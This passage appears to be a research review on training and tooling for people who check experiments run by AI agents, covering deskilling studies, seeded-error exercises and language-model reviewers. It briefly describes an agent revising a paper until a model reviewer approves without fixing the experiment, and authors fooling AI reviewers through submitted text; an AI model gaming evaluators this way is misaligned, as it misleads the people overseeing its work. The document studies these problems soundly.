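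The problem can go unnoticed for a generation. Many of the first operators of automated plants had earlier run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on skills later operators would not have. Machine learning may be at the same stage, since most people who now check agents' experiments learned to do research before agents existed.

The comparison with control rooms holds only in part. An operator may have seconds to react, while a checker can take a week, rerun the code and look things up, so slow reactions and rusty manual skills matter little in research. But a checker still has to know what to suspect, and if that knowledge comes mainly from practice, the argument applies. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

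### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when they have AI help. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. It tested concepts, reading code and debugging, which people need to supervise code written by AI.

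The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group was not significantly faster. The estimate is rough because each group had only 26 people, and the reported p-value of 0.01 implies a 95% interval of about 4 to 30 percentage points for the gap.

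The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think the first group learned the library by fixing their errors. The researchers had not planned to compare types of question, so the debugging result is weaker evidence than the overall result.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

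| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
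| Repeatedly had it debug or verify the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who used one of the first three patterns scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own pattern, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners. People who retyped the AI's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it.

The experiment lasted about an hour and measured knowledge of one library, not the ability to check research. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents leave the person even less to do, but the experiment did not test this.

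### Other experiments on learning with AI

Larger experiments on simpler tasks have given similar results. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people 11 fraction problems, with or without help from GPT-5, and then three more without help. People who had been given the AI solved 71% of the last three, and the others solved 77%. In the AI group, those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

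An earlier version of the experiment had found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak participants could pass this filter only by copying the AI's answers, so it made the group without AI look better. In the later experiment, they tested everyone before giving out access to the AI, which removed most of this bias.

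*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this research and includes a contrary result. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations among 211 people, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked for explanations of concepts. In a trial with about a thousand school pupils, Bastani and colleagues found that practising with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor lowered later exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints instead of solutions did no detectable harm. Fan concludes that the effect seems to depend on how much of the thinking people do themselves. No trial has yet randomly assigned how much thinking people do, because researchers can control what the AI offers but not how people use it.

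### Colonoscopies without the AI

People can also lose a skill they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, which they used only on some days. The researchers compared only the examinations done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

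This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but the patients may have differed in other ways, and the doctors may have been busier. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original rate. That difference may be chance, but a change in patients or workload could explain it more easily than a loss of unaided skill.

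*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no lasting loss of skill among doctors in Norway. Thirteen doctors carried out 5,013 examinations before they had AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. In these three phases, the six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. After its removal, their rate did not differ significantly from the first phase, so there was no clear sign that they had learned from it.

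Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their trial also can't rule out a substantial loss, because the 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

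These doctors had learned their skill before the software arrived. A student who starts research with agents may never learn to check experiments, so the programmer study is closer to the student's situation. None of these studies measured how well researchers check experiments.

### Substitutes for running experiments

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that researchers will need more training in judgement, but its authors admit they do not know how to teach it without the years of hands-on work that used to build it. Several methods might work, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

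One way to learn is to practise finding deliberately planted errors and see the answer immediately. Working checkers rarely get such feedback, because someone who approves a faulty paper may never find out. Practice with feedback can work well for other skills. Fan cites a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts, and improved by almost one standard deviation. Similarly, Britain's PERFORMS scheme gives people who read breast-screening images sets of cases with known diagnoses and shows them what they missed.

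Research on baggage screening suggests that practice helps less when the faults are unfamiliar. In 2004, McCarley and colleagues had volunteers search X-ray images of bags for knives over five sessions. The volunteers became faster and more accurate because they got better at recognising knives, not because they searched more effectively. They did worse when unfamiliar knives appeared. Bainbridge warned that training people to recognise known faults does not prepare them for unknown ones, and recommended teaching general strategies. For experiments, that would mean teaching trainees to design a negative control as well as to spot a leak. This training would probably take many sessions, since a one-day workshop did little for the *BMJ*'s reviewers.

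Trainees can also study faulty examples with the errors already explained. Große and Renkl (2007) tested this with worked solutions to probability problems. Incorrect solutions helped students who already knew the subject fairly well, while weaker students did better when the errors were marked. A beginner in machine learning could therefore start with papers whose faults are public, such as the workshop paper that Yamada and colleagues annotated or the civil-war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected, and move on to unmarked errors later.

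Reproducing published papers is closer to the old training. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends making it a core part of research education, along with hands-on experiments, even where a model can already predict the outcome. Students have a published result to aim for, and when they fail to reach it they have to debug, which Shen and Tamkin linked to learning. But none of these studies measured whether reproducing papers makes students better at checking experiments. Reproducing a paper also takes weeks, and students could have an agent do the work, in which case they would learn much less.

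Predicting results takes only minutes. Before opening the results, the trainee gives a probability $p$ that, say, the new method will beat the baseline. A common way to score such predictions is the Brier score, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{score} = (p-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the method wins and 0.64 if it loses, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. In forecasting tournaments about world politics, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved such scores by 6 to 11%, and that practice also helped. A checker whose prediction fails has reason to look for a fault in the experiment or a gap in their own understanding. But the results have to be sound. If leakage raised a method's score from 81% to 95%, a trainee who correctly predicted 81% would learn to expect 95%.

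The last option is to work unaided for a period before delegating. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that new researchers do the skill-building parts of each phase of research without AI until they can perform and assess them independently. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) suggests that the amount of unaided work could be fairly small. It argues that a student who understands a statistical method in depth, and has worked through a difficult case by hand, can see when an agent misapplies it. The programmer and fraction experiments give this option the most direct support, because both compared people who practised with and without AI, but they can't show how long the unaided period should last.

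It may also be hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out that copying AI output is the rational choice for a doctoral student short of time and money, unless the institution gives guidance. Changing the software may help a little. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when requests cost less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reduced this reliance with feedback that made people reflect on their own thinking. But it leaves open the problem of getting people who have used AI to work better without it than people who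 never had it.

### An exercise with ten experiments

Several of these methods fit into one exercise. A teacher has an agent run ten small experiments and plants a serious error in four of them:

| Seeded error | Where the trainee can find it | A test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The code chooses the model's inputs using all the data, then splits the data | Code | Shuffle the labels and rerun everything |
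| The code records a loss of zero whenever a batch fails | Code and logs | Count the losses that are exactly zero |
| The new method had 40 tuning runs and the baseline had two | Trace | Compare the baseline with published scores |
| The paper reports ten seeds, but only three ran | Trace | Count the runs |

The teacher should plant the first three errors before the runs, so that the logs and the reported numbers match the faulty code. Otherwise trainees can look for signs of editing instead of faults in the experiment. At least two of the six sound experiments should have surprisingly good results, so that trainees don't learn to reject every high score.

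The sound experiments need careful checking too, preferably with an independent second version. *Into the Unknown* found that agents make plenty of errors that nobody planted. If a trainee finds a real error that the teacher missed, it should count as a detection.

The trainee has 45 minutes to check each experiment using its paper, code and trace, and does not know how many of the experiments are faulty. They predict the main result before reading it. At the end they state whether the experiment contains a serious error, where it is and which test would expose it. The teacher then spends 15 minutes showing them the answer and the result of their test. The exercise takes five two-hour sessions, with two experiments in each.

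Suppose a trainee reviews ten experiments, four with seeded errors and six sound, and reports errors in five. Three of the reports identify seeded errors, and two concern sound experiments. The detection rate is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 2 out of 6, or 33%. The trainee's score is the difference, 42 percentage points. A trainee who accepts or rejects every experiment scores zero. If a trainee flags a faulty experiment for the wrong reason, the seeded error counts as missed.

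One round, with four seeded errors, is too short to rank people. Someone who finds half of such errors in the long run will find at least three of the four 31% of the time. Even after ten rounds, with 40 seeded errors in total, the standard error of the detection rate is about 8 percentage points. Later rounds should contain fewer errors, and sometimes none, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. They should also include kinds of fault the trainee has never practised on. To test whether the exercise works, a teacher could compare its graduates with students who spent the same hours running experiments themselves, testing both groups on faults new to them.

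### Editors, auditors and statisticians

Many people judge work they did not do, which is a reason to doubt that checkers must first spend years running experiments. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that agents could improve the training of particle physicists. Students spend much of their time on software. If agents wrote most of it, students could practise judging whether a result is trustworthy, which is how senior physicists already contribute. Students would still have to understand the code and validate whatever an agent added. But most senior physicists wrote their own code as students, so their example shows only that people can still judge well after they stop coding.

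Auditors are a better example for this side. They need not have kept a company's books, and they learn largely by auditing under a senior colleague who reviews their work. This supports training people on seeded errors, which is also practice in checking. However, auditors have detailed accounting standards to check against, and no complete set of standards exists for machine learning experiments.

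A statistician who reviews a drug trial has probably analysed many data sets and made some of the mistakes the review is meant to catch, but has usually not treated the patients. Many editors of scientific journals were researchers first. Similarly, a checker may need practice only in the parts of the work where faults arise. Someone who has split data and debugged a scoring program might judge experiments well without having tuned a large network.

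The evidence that experience makes people good checkers is also thin, as the earlier results for journal reviewers and accountants suggest. But these people all had some practical experience, so the results don't show that someone with none would do as well.

Agents also let a novice see far more experiments. A student who runs one a week sees about 50 a year, while an agent could run ten a day. But students who only read an agent's finished reports usually don't find out what was wrong with an experiment, as they would by debugging it. If someone verifies only 20 of the agent's experiments in a year, the student gets reliable feedback on only those 20, however many they read. Agents can help more by producing practice material. An exercise might consist of ten complete experiments with code and logs, six of them sound and four flawed. Preparing it would once have been a lot of work, but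 now most of the effort would go into making sure that the six really are sound.

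## Language-model reviewers as aids and hazards

A person checking an agent-run experiment can ask a language model to look for faults in the paper, the code or the trace. How much this helps depends on whether the model finds errors the person would have missed and whether the person still checks as carefully as they would alone.

### Two tests of an auditing agent

*DiscoveryAgent* reports two experiments in which the audit agent that traced the ProteinGym download looked for errors. This agent can search every query, result and code version that the research system has saved.

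The first test involved no human reviewers. The team took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and used a language model to falsify 25 of them, for example by inflating an effect, changing a sample size or deleting a caveat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The team repeated the test with five different selections of 25 claims.

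The results are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Recall $R$ is another name for the detection rate. Precision $P$ is the share of the flagged claims that really are false. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The auditor had to find the 25 false claims among 50. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged an F1 of 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. For comparison, an auditor that flagged 25 claims, 24 of them false, would have precision, recall and F1 of 0.96, and one that flagged all 50 would have an F1 of 0.67. With only the report, GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore have flagged very few claims. If at least half of its flags were right, it found only four or five of the false ones.

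The high score applies to a narrow task. Every false claim contradicted the record, so the auditor only had to find the right entry and compare the two. If the code had leaked test data and the report had stated the resulting score accurately, the claim would have counted as supported. The organisation of the record also mattered. Auditors did worse with the traces of two other research agents. In one of those tests, the falsified report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

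In the second experiment, eight machine learning researchers each had an hour to find errors in a paper about protein mutations, based on one of the system's runs. The team had planted 36 errors in the paper. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code, and were not allowed to use AI. The other four also had the saved records and the audit agent. The first group found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, and the second group found 3.50.

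The groups were tiny, but the difference is probably real. If all four people with the audit agent did better than all four without it, random assignment alone would produce that result only once in 70 times. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The group without the agent found only one planted error in total, so finding one more would have cut the ratio from fourteen to seven.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the audit agent from the effect of the trace, because one group had both and the other had neither. Some planted errors may have been visible only in the logs. A more informative design would add a group with the trace but no AI, and another with the code and an ordinary coding agent. The people who built the system also ran the study. They removed the errors they considered easy, which probably lowered both groups' scores.

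Even the reviewers with the audit agent found less than 10% of the planted errors. They had less than two minutes per error and timed themselves. In the automated test, the auditor had a list of claims to verify, while these reviewers had to decide what to ask about, which may explain much of the gap between the two results.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose a person misses 70% of errors, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, and a model misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss $0.7\times0.3$, or 21%. But the misses may be correlated, as those of Panko's students probably were. If $p$ and $q$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between misses,

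$$P(\text{both miss})=pq+\rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

With a correlation of 0.4, the combined miss rate is $0.21+0.4\times0.21$, or about 29%. The model still helps the person a great deal, since the person would miss 70% alone, but the person adds almost nothing to the model, which would miss 30% alone. At a correlation of about 0.43, the person would catch none of the errors the model missed.

The same formula shows what a second model would add:

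| Checker added to a model that misses 30% | Misses alone | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70% | 0 | 21% |
| Person | 70% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Second model | 30% | 0.4 | 17% |
| Second model | 30% | 0.8 | 26% |

If a second model tends to miss the same errors as the first, a human reviewer can add more than the second model does, even if the person finds far fewer errors overall.

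### Where models and people overlap

The best available evidence on this overlap comes from published science outside machine learning. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read the code and supplementary files and make up to five criticisms per paper.

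Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as the same if they made the same point about the same part of a paper. They compared each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, and about 21% of the pairs matched when both reviewers were AIs, compared with about 3% when both were human.

These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the length of the reviews. AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and human reviews about nine. Two reviews that make the same four points form 16 pairs of points, of which only 4 match, so complete agreement gives 25%. With nine points each, complete agreement gives 11%. By this rough calculation, the AI reviewers made mostly the same points as each other, while human reviewers shared roughly a quarter of theirs. The three models came from different companies, so using models from several developers does not guarantee independent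 checks.

Models and humans overlapped much less. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as the 26% that another human raised. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched no human criticism, and 82% of those were correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brings in new points, but a second and third mostly repeat the first. But low overlap doesn't prove that reviewers miss faults independently, because two reviewers may notice the same fault and write about others, especially if one can list only five.

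The scientists' comments also revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms, which accounted for 54 of 260 comments. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, but the expert explained that CERN keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to share it. In another 46 comments, the scientists said a review demanded too much, and in 37 they said it called something missing that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air pollution study had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction over several lines and gave an equation for it.

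Forty-five comments praised the models' attention to statistics and methods, and 28 praised them for reading the code. One expert said they don't regularly read the code themselves because it takes too long. GPT-5.2's criticisms scored higher overall than the best human reviewer's, but this doesn't show that a model can replace a panel whose members notice different things.

### AI reviews at two conferences

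In 2025, the AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reviews cost less than a dollar per paper and took less than a day to generate.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, 54% of those asked about the AI reviews found them useful and 20% did not. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. People chose whether to answer, and every paper in the pilot had an AI review, so the pilot can't show whether the reviews improved decisions.

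Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with a planted error. It found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt that asked for a review. The system examined each paper in five passes, each with its own focus, and could run code or search the literature in some of them. It found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those about a paper's significance. The pass dedicated to significance had found 53% of the significance errors, so the system dropped some findings when it wrote the final review. The test did not count false alarms, and another model judged whether each review had caught the error.

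*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which a language model commented on human reviews rather than on the papers. About an hour after a reviewer posted a review, the system could point out vague comments, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group.

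Two researchers preferred the revised review to the original in 89 of 100 cases without knowing which was which, but Thakkar and colleagues had picked cases where the reviewer adopted most of the suggestions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial showed that a model can make reviews clearer, but it did not test whether reviewers found more errors, because the system had instructions not to suggest new criticisms.

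### Trusting the model too much or too little

The calculation for a second checker assumed that the person works as carefully with the model as without it. That assumption can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it as one otherwise would. Suppose there are 100 errors, and the person alone would find 30 and the model 70. If their misses are independent, together they find 79. If the person stops looking and accepts the model's list, they find only 70, even though two checkers have signed off on the experiment.

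People can also trust a model too little. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) notes that people sometimes reject a machine's suggestions even when they are accurate. If the person in this example dismisses half of the real errors that only the model found, the total falls to about 55, so too little trust does more harm than too much. If the model is weak and finds only 20 of the 100 errors, the total is 44 with careful joint work, 37 if the person dismisses half of the model's extra findings, and 20 if the person relies on the model alone, so overtrust is the worse mistake. A checker therefore needs to know how well the model detects the kind of error in question.

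There is little direct evidence on which mistake reviewers make more often. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes overreliance as a well-documented risk in other fields, and cites studies of data annotation and programming in which AI output changed what people produced. But it says experiments still need to test whether reviewers catch a model's errors or pass them on.

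Reviewers at the two conferences showed no sign of wholesale deference to the AI. Most AAAI reviewers who answered said that the AI review had not changed their view, and ICLR reviewers adopted only 17.7% of the suggestions. But these reviewers had a model's comments in addition to their own work, and those who have a model write part of the review may behave differently. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an analysis in which an AI-assisted review was associated with an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher, or 4.9 points higher for borderline papers. This link is only suggestive, because the use of AI was inferred rather than observed.

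### False alarms and clean reports

The scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the lowest-rated human reviewers. The AI reviewers' criticisms were therefore wrong about twice as often as those of the top-rated humans. Some of these verdicts are debatable, because two scientists who judged the same criticism agreed on its correctness only 86% of the time.

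False alarms become a bigger problem when real errors are rare. Suppose a model flags 70% of faulty experiments and 10% of sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 experiments are faulty, the model raises 140 correct alarms and 80 false ones. If better agents reduce the number of faulty experiments to 20, it raises 14 correct alarms and 98 false ones. At two hours per alarm, a checker would spend 196 hours on sound experiments to find 14 faulty ones, and might well start dismissing alarms without investigating them.

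Requiring the model to point to its evidence helps. In one session of the human study, the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency, and the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The agent then distinguished the two quantities and withdrew the objection. Resolving the false alarm required a reviewer who understood the figure, and a less confident reviewer might have reported the supposed inconsistency as an error.

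A more selective model can raise fewer false alarms, but it may also find less. Kim and colleagues later tested newer models, using another model as the judge. GPT-5.4 made fewer poor criticisms than GPT-5.2, but it also raised fewer of the good points that human reviewers had made (27% against 32%). When allowed 15 criticisms instead of five, GPT-5.4 raised 42% of those points with no loss of precision. A checker should therefore not tightly limit the number of findings.

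A report with no findings carries a different risk, because people may treat it as clearance. In the example with 200 faulty experiments, the model flags nothing in 60 of them and in 720 sound ones, so an experiment with a clean report still has an 8% chance of being faulty, down from 20% before the review. If the faults are of a kind that the model misses 90% of the time, 180 faulty experiments pass along with the 720 sound ones, and a clean report leaves the chance of a fault unchanged at 20%.

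### Judging the text instead of the experiment

A reviewer can also judge a paper by its writing instead of by whether its results are sound. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) notes that a model asked to anticipate criticism can change a paper's claims, and that a model used as an evaluator can prefer the new version. This preference does not mean the evidence is better. An agent that revises its paper until a language-model reviewer approves may therefore improve the wording without fixing a faulty experiment.

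Models might also favour text that other models wrote. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*. At first, there seemed to be an additional effect when both the paper and the review were AI-assisted. But according to the *Arms Race* paper, they also found that AI-assisted reviews are more lenient towards weaker papers in general. If AI-assisted papers are weaker on average, that leniency could look like favouritism, so this evidence does not establish that models prefer model-written text.

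The opposite bias can occur when authors disclose how they used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers doubted papers that disclosed AI-run experiments, even though they had not checked the code or the data, but found no such bias when AI had only assisted the authors. This bias gives authors a reason to understate an agent's role, which would deprive human checkers of useful information. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers through the text they submit, a problem *Science News* covered under the headline *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026).

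All these problems are worst when the model sees only the paper. A checker can reduce them by asking the model to compare specific claims with the trace or to rerun an analysis, since polished wording doesn't change the logged numbers.

### Ways of dividing the work

**The person judges before consulting the model.** They write down their findings and verdict before seeing the model's. This protects the independence that makes a second checker useful, and it leaves a record of what each one found. The ICLR trial used this order, and reviewers did revise their work afterwards. But the trial didn't test whether this order works better than the reverse, because it compared feedback with no feedback. It also concerned clarity. The main drawback of this order is that the person may take hours to find errors that the model would have found in minutes.

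**Consulting the model first, then verifying,** is faster and suits a checker who has far more experiments than time to check them. Reviewers in the *DiscoveryAgent* study who could question the audit agent from the start found more errors than those without it. Of their 33 reported findings, 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 could be false alarms or real errors that nobody had planted. The danger is that the person looks only where the model's list points, so errors missing from the list go unchecked.

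Indirect evidence from several sources supports giving the model and the person different tasks. The experts in the study by Kim and colleagues praised the models for checking statistics and code, but criticised them for misjudging what matters in a field. The AAAI system was much better at finding errors of correctness than errors about significance. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* identifies checking claims and reproducing results as the most promising uses of models. For an agent-run experiment, the model could trace every number to the logs and compare the code with the stated method. The person could decide whether the baseline was fair, whether the test suited the question and whether the conclusion followed.

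This division should not be rigid, because a person who knows the field can direct the model to faults it would not have looked for. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a genetics project in which an audit after the run found that the research agent had identified families of related genes by the first letters of their names. It had grouped all genes whose names begin with CD, although many are unrelated, and this undermined the conclusion of a whole round of research.

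**Several narrow questions can work better than one broad one.** The AAAI system's lead over a single prompt, 64% against 43%, supports this, although the system also had tools that the single prompt may have lacked. A checker can ask separately about leakage, the baseline, the number of runs and the conclusion, and keep the individual answers, because merging them into one summary can lose findings, as happened with the errors about significance.

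NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* describes a planned trial for the 2026 conference that will compare open-ended use of a model with more structured guidance. Senior reviewers who do not know which method a reviewer used will assess the reviews. Their assessments will show which method produces reviews they consider better, but not necessarily which one finds more errors.

To measure detection directly, researchers could plant errors and randomly assign people to judge the work before or after consulting a language-model reviewer. If people found 50% of the errors in one order and 60% in the other, each group would need about 380 chances to find an error for the trial to detect the difference reliably. In practice it would need more, because results from the same person are related to each other. The *DiscoveryAgent* study had four people and 36 errors per group, or 144 chances.

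## Whether checking will itself be automated

Agents are taking over the running of experiments and may soon take over the checking too. If they do, researchers who spend years learning to check will see their skill automated. How close models are to this depends on the kind of checking: tracing numbers to their source, spotting known faults of method, rerunning and probing the experiment, or judging whether the evidence answers the question.

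### Tracing numbers

Models with access to the full record already check experiments well. In the *DiscoveryAgent* test, GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly all the claims that contradicted the trace.

Models also find mistakes in published papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in AI papers that had passed human review. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, these included errors in formulas, calculations and figures, and the average number per paper at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The counts don't include mistakes the checker missed, and the average may have risen simply because papers became longer. Qazinform also cites a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, in which 35% said that a Google checking tool had identified errors in their manuscripts.

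Of the four kinds of checking, this is the closest to full automation, provided that the trace is complete. But models still make mistakes. The one that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested accepted many numbers with a wrong source.

### Spotting known faults of method

The best evidence for automation is *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a preprint (not yet peer reviewed) posted on the medical site medRxiv in October 2026. Ruslan Rust's group at the University of Southern California gave 15 language models the altered papers from the 2008 *BMJ* trial, whose human reviewers had found 27% of the planted errors by the preprint's count. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, finding 96%, according to Geekweek's Polish news report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*. Even the weakest model found more than half. None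 of the models had been specially trained to review medical papers, and their average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

The 2008 study is public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of its errors. To test for this, the group also used 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after training had ended. These trials had the same 14 types of error, and the models had no internet access. The best detection rate was 99%, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

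The comparison with people is less fair, because some of the *BMJ*'s reviewers probably stopped looking early. A model doesn't, as the computer scientist Nihar Shah points out in a quote in Geekweek. The models also know standards for clinical trials that were not yet in general use in 2008. Reviewers today would probably do much better than 27% if told to list every error. But even Panko's students, who knew they were looking for errors, found only 63% of them.

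The grading is another possible weakness. According to a Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key. Anthropic makes both of them and the winning model. An answer key limits favouritism, because the judge only checks whether a review mentions a particular error. But a judge that counts vague mentions would raise every model's score.

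False alarms are a more practical problem. The models reported faults in 14 to 29% of cases where the group had planted none. If a case is a whole paper, the models would raise false alarms on that share of unaltered papers. If it is one of the 14 error types, they would raise about two to four per unaltered paper on average. Some of these alarms may have been correct, since the fault the models reported most often in unaltered papers, including some from leading journals, was that the results did not support the conclusions well enough.

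Even a 96% detection rate leaves errors behind. If a model misses errors independently, the chance that it finds all 14 in one paper is

$$0.96^{14}\approx 0.56$$

The result may not carry over to machine learning either. Clinical trials follow strict rules, so a model can check a trial against each one. The models also had only the papers, and many faults in an agent-run experiment are visible only in the code or the trace.

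Models did much worse on similar tests a year earlier. *FLAWS* (Shah, 2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, producing 713 paper-error pairs in which the error undermined a key claim. GPT-5, the best of five models, found only 39.1% of the errors, even with ten guesses at the faulty passage. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* used 91 real errors that had led to corrections or retractions, and no model found more than about 21%. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, November 2025) reported that models could not reliably detect omissions or faults of method in reports of medical trials.

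The rise from 39% to 96% overstates how fast models are improving, because the tests differ. In *FLAWS* a model had to locate an error of almost any kind, while the altered medical papers contained many errors of familiar types. The difference in tests seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, and running Claude Opus 5.5 on *FLAWS* would show how much of it comes from better models.

### Rerunning and probing

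Agents have made it much cheaper to rerun published work. Qazinform reports that researchers at SAI Labs had agents extract the main claims from 168 papers accepted for oral presentation at ICML 2026, download the materials and rerun experiments where they could. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight.

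These numbers don't show that most of the papers are wrong, because an agent may fail to reproduce a true claim if it lacks data or computing power or makes a mistake. Someone has to investigate each failure. The chemist Sebastian Pios did this when an AI model's predictions of boiling points kept disagreeing with a standard reference database. He assumed that the model was wrong, but when he went back to the original literature, he found that the errors were in the database.

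Rerunning an experiment can take an agent hours, and agents often still need help with tasks of that length. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's report *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* says that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The figure leaves out failed tasks, and it doesn't measure how often people caught a wrong result, because an intervention could be anything from answering a question to correcting a serious error. Nearly half of the successful tasks needed no help.

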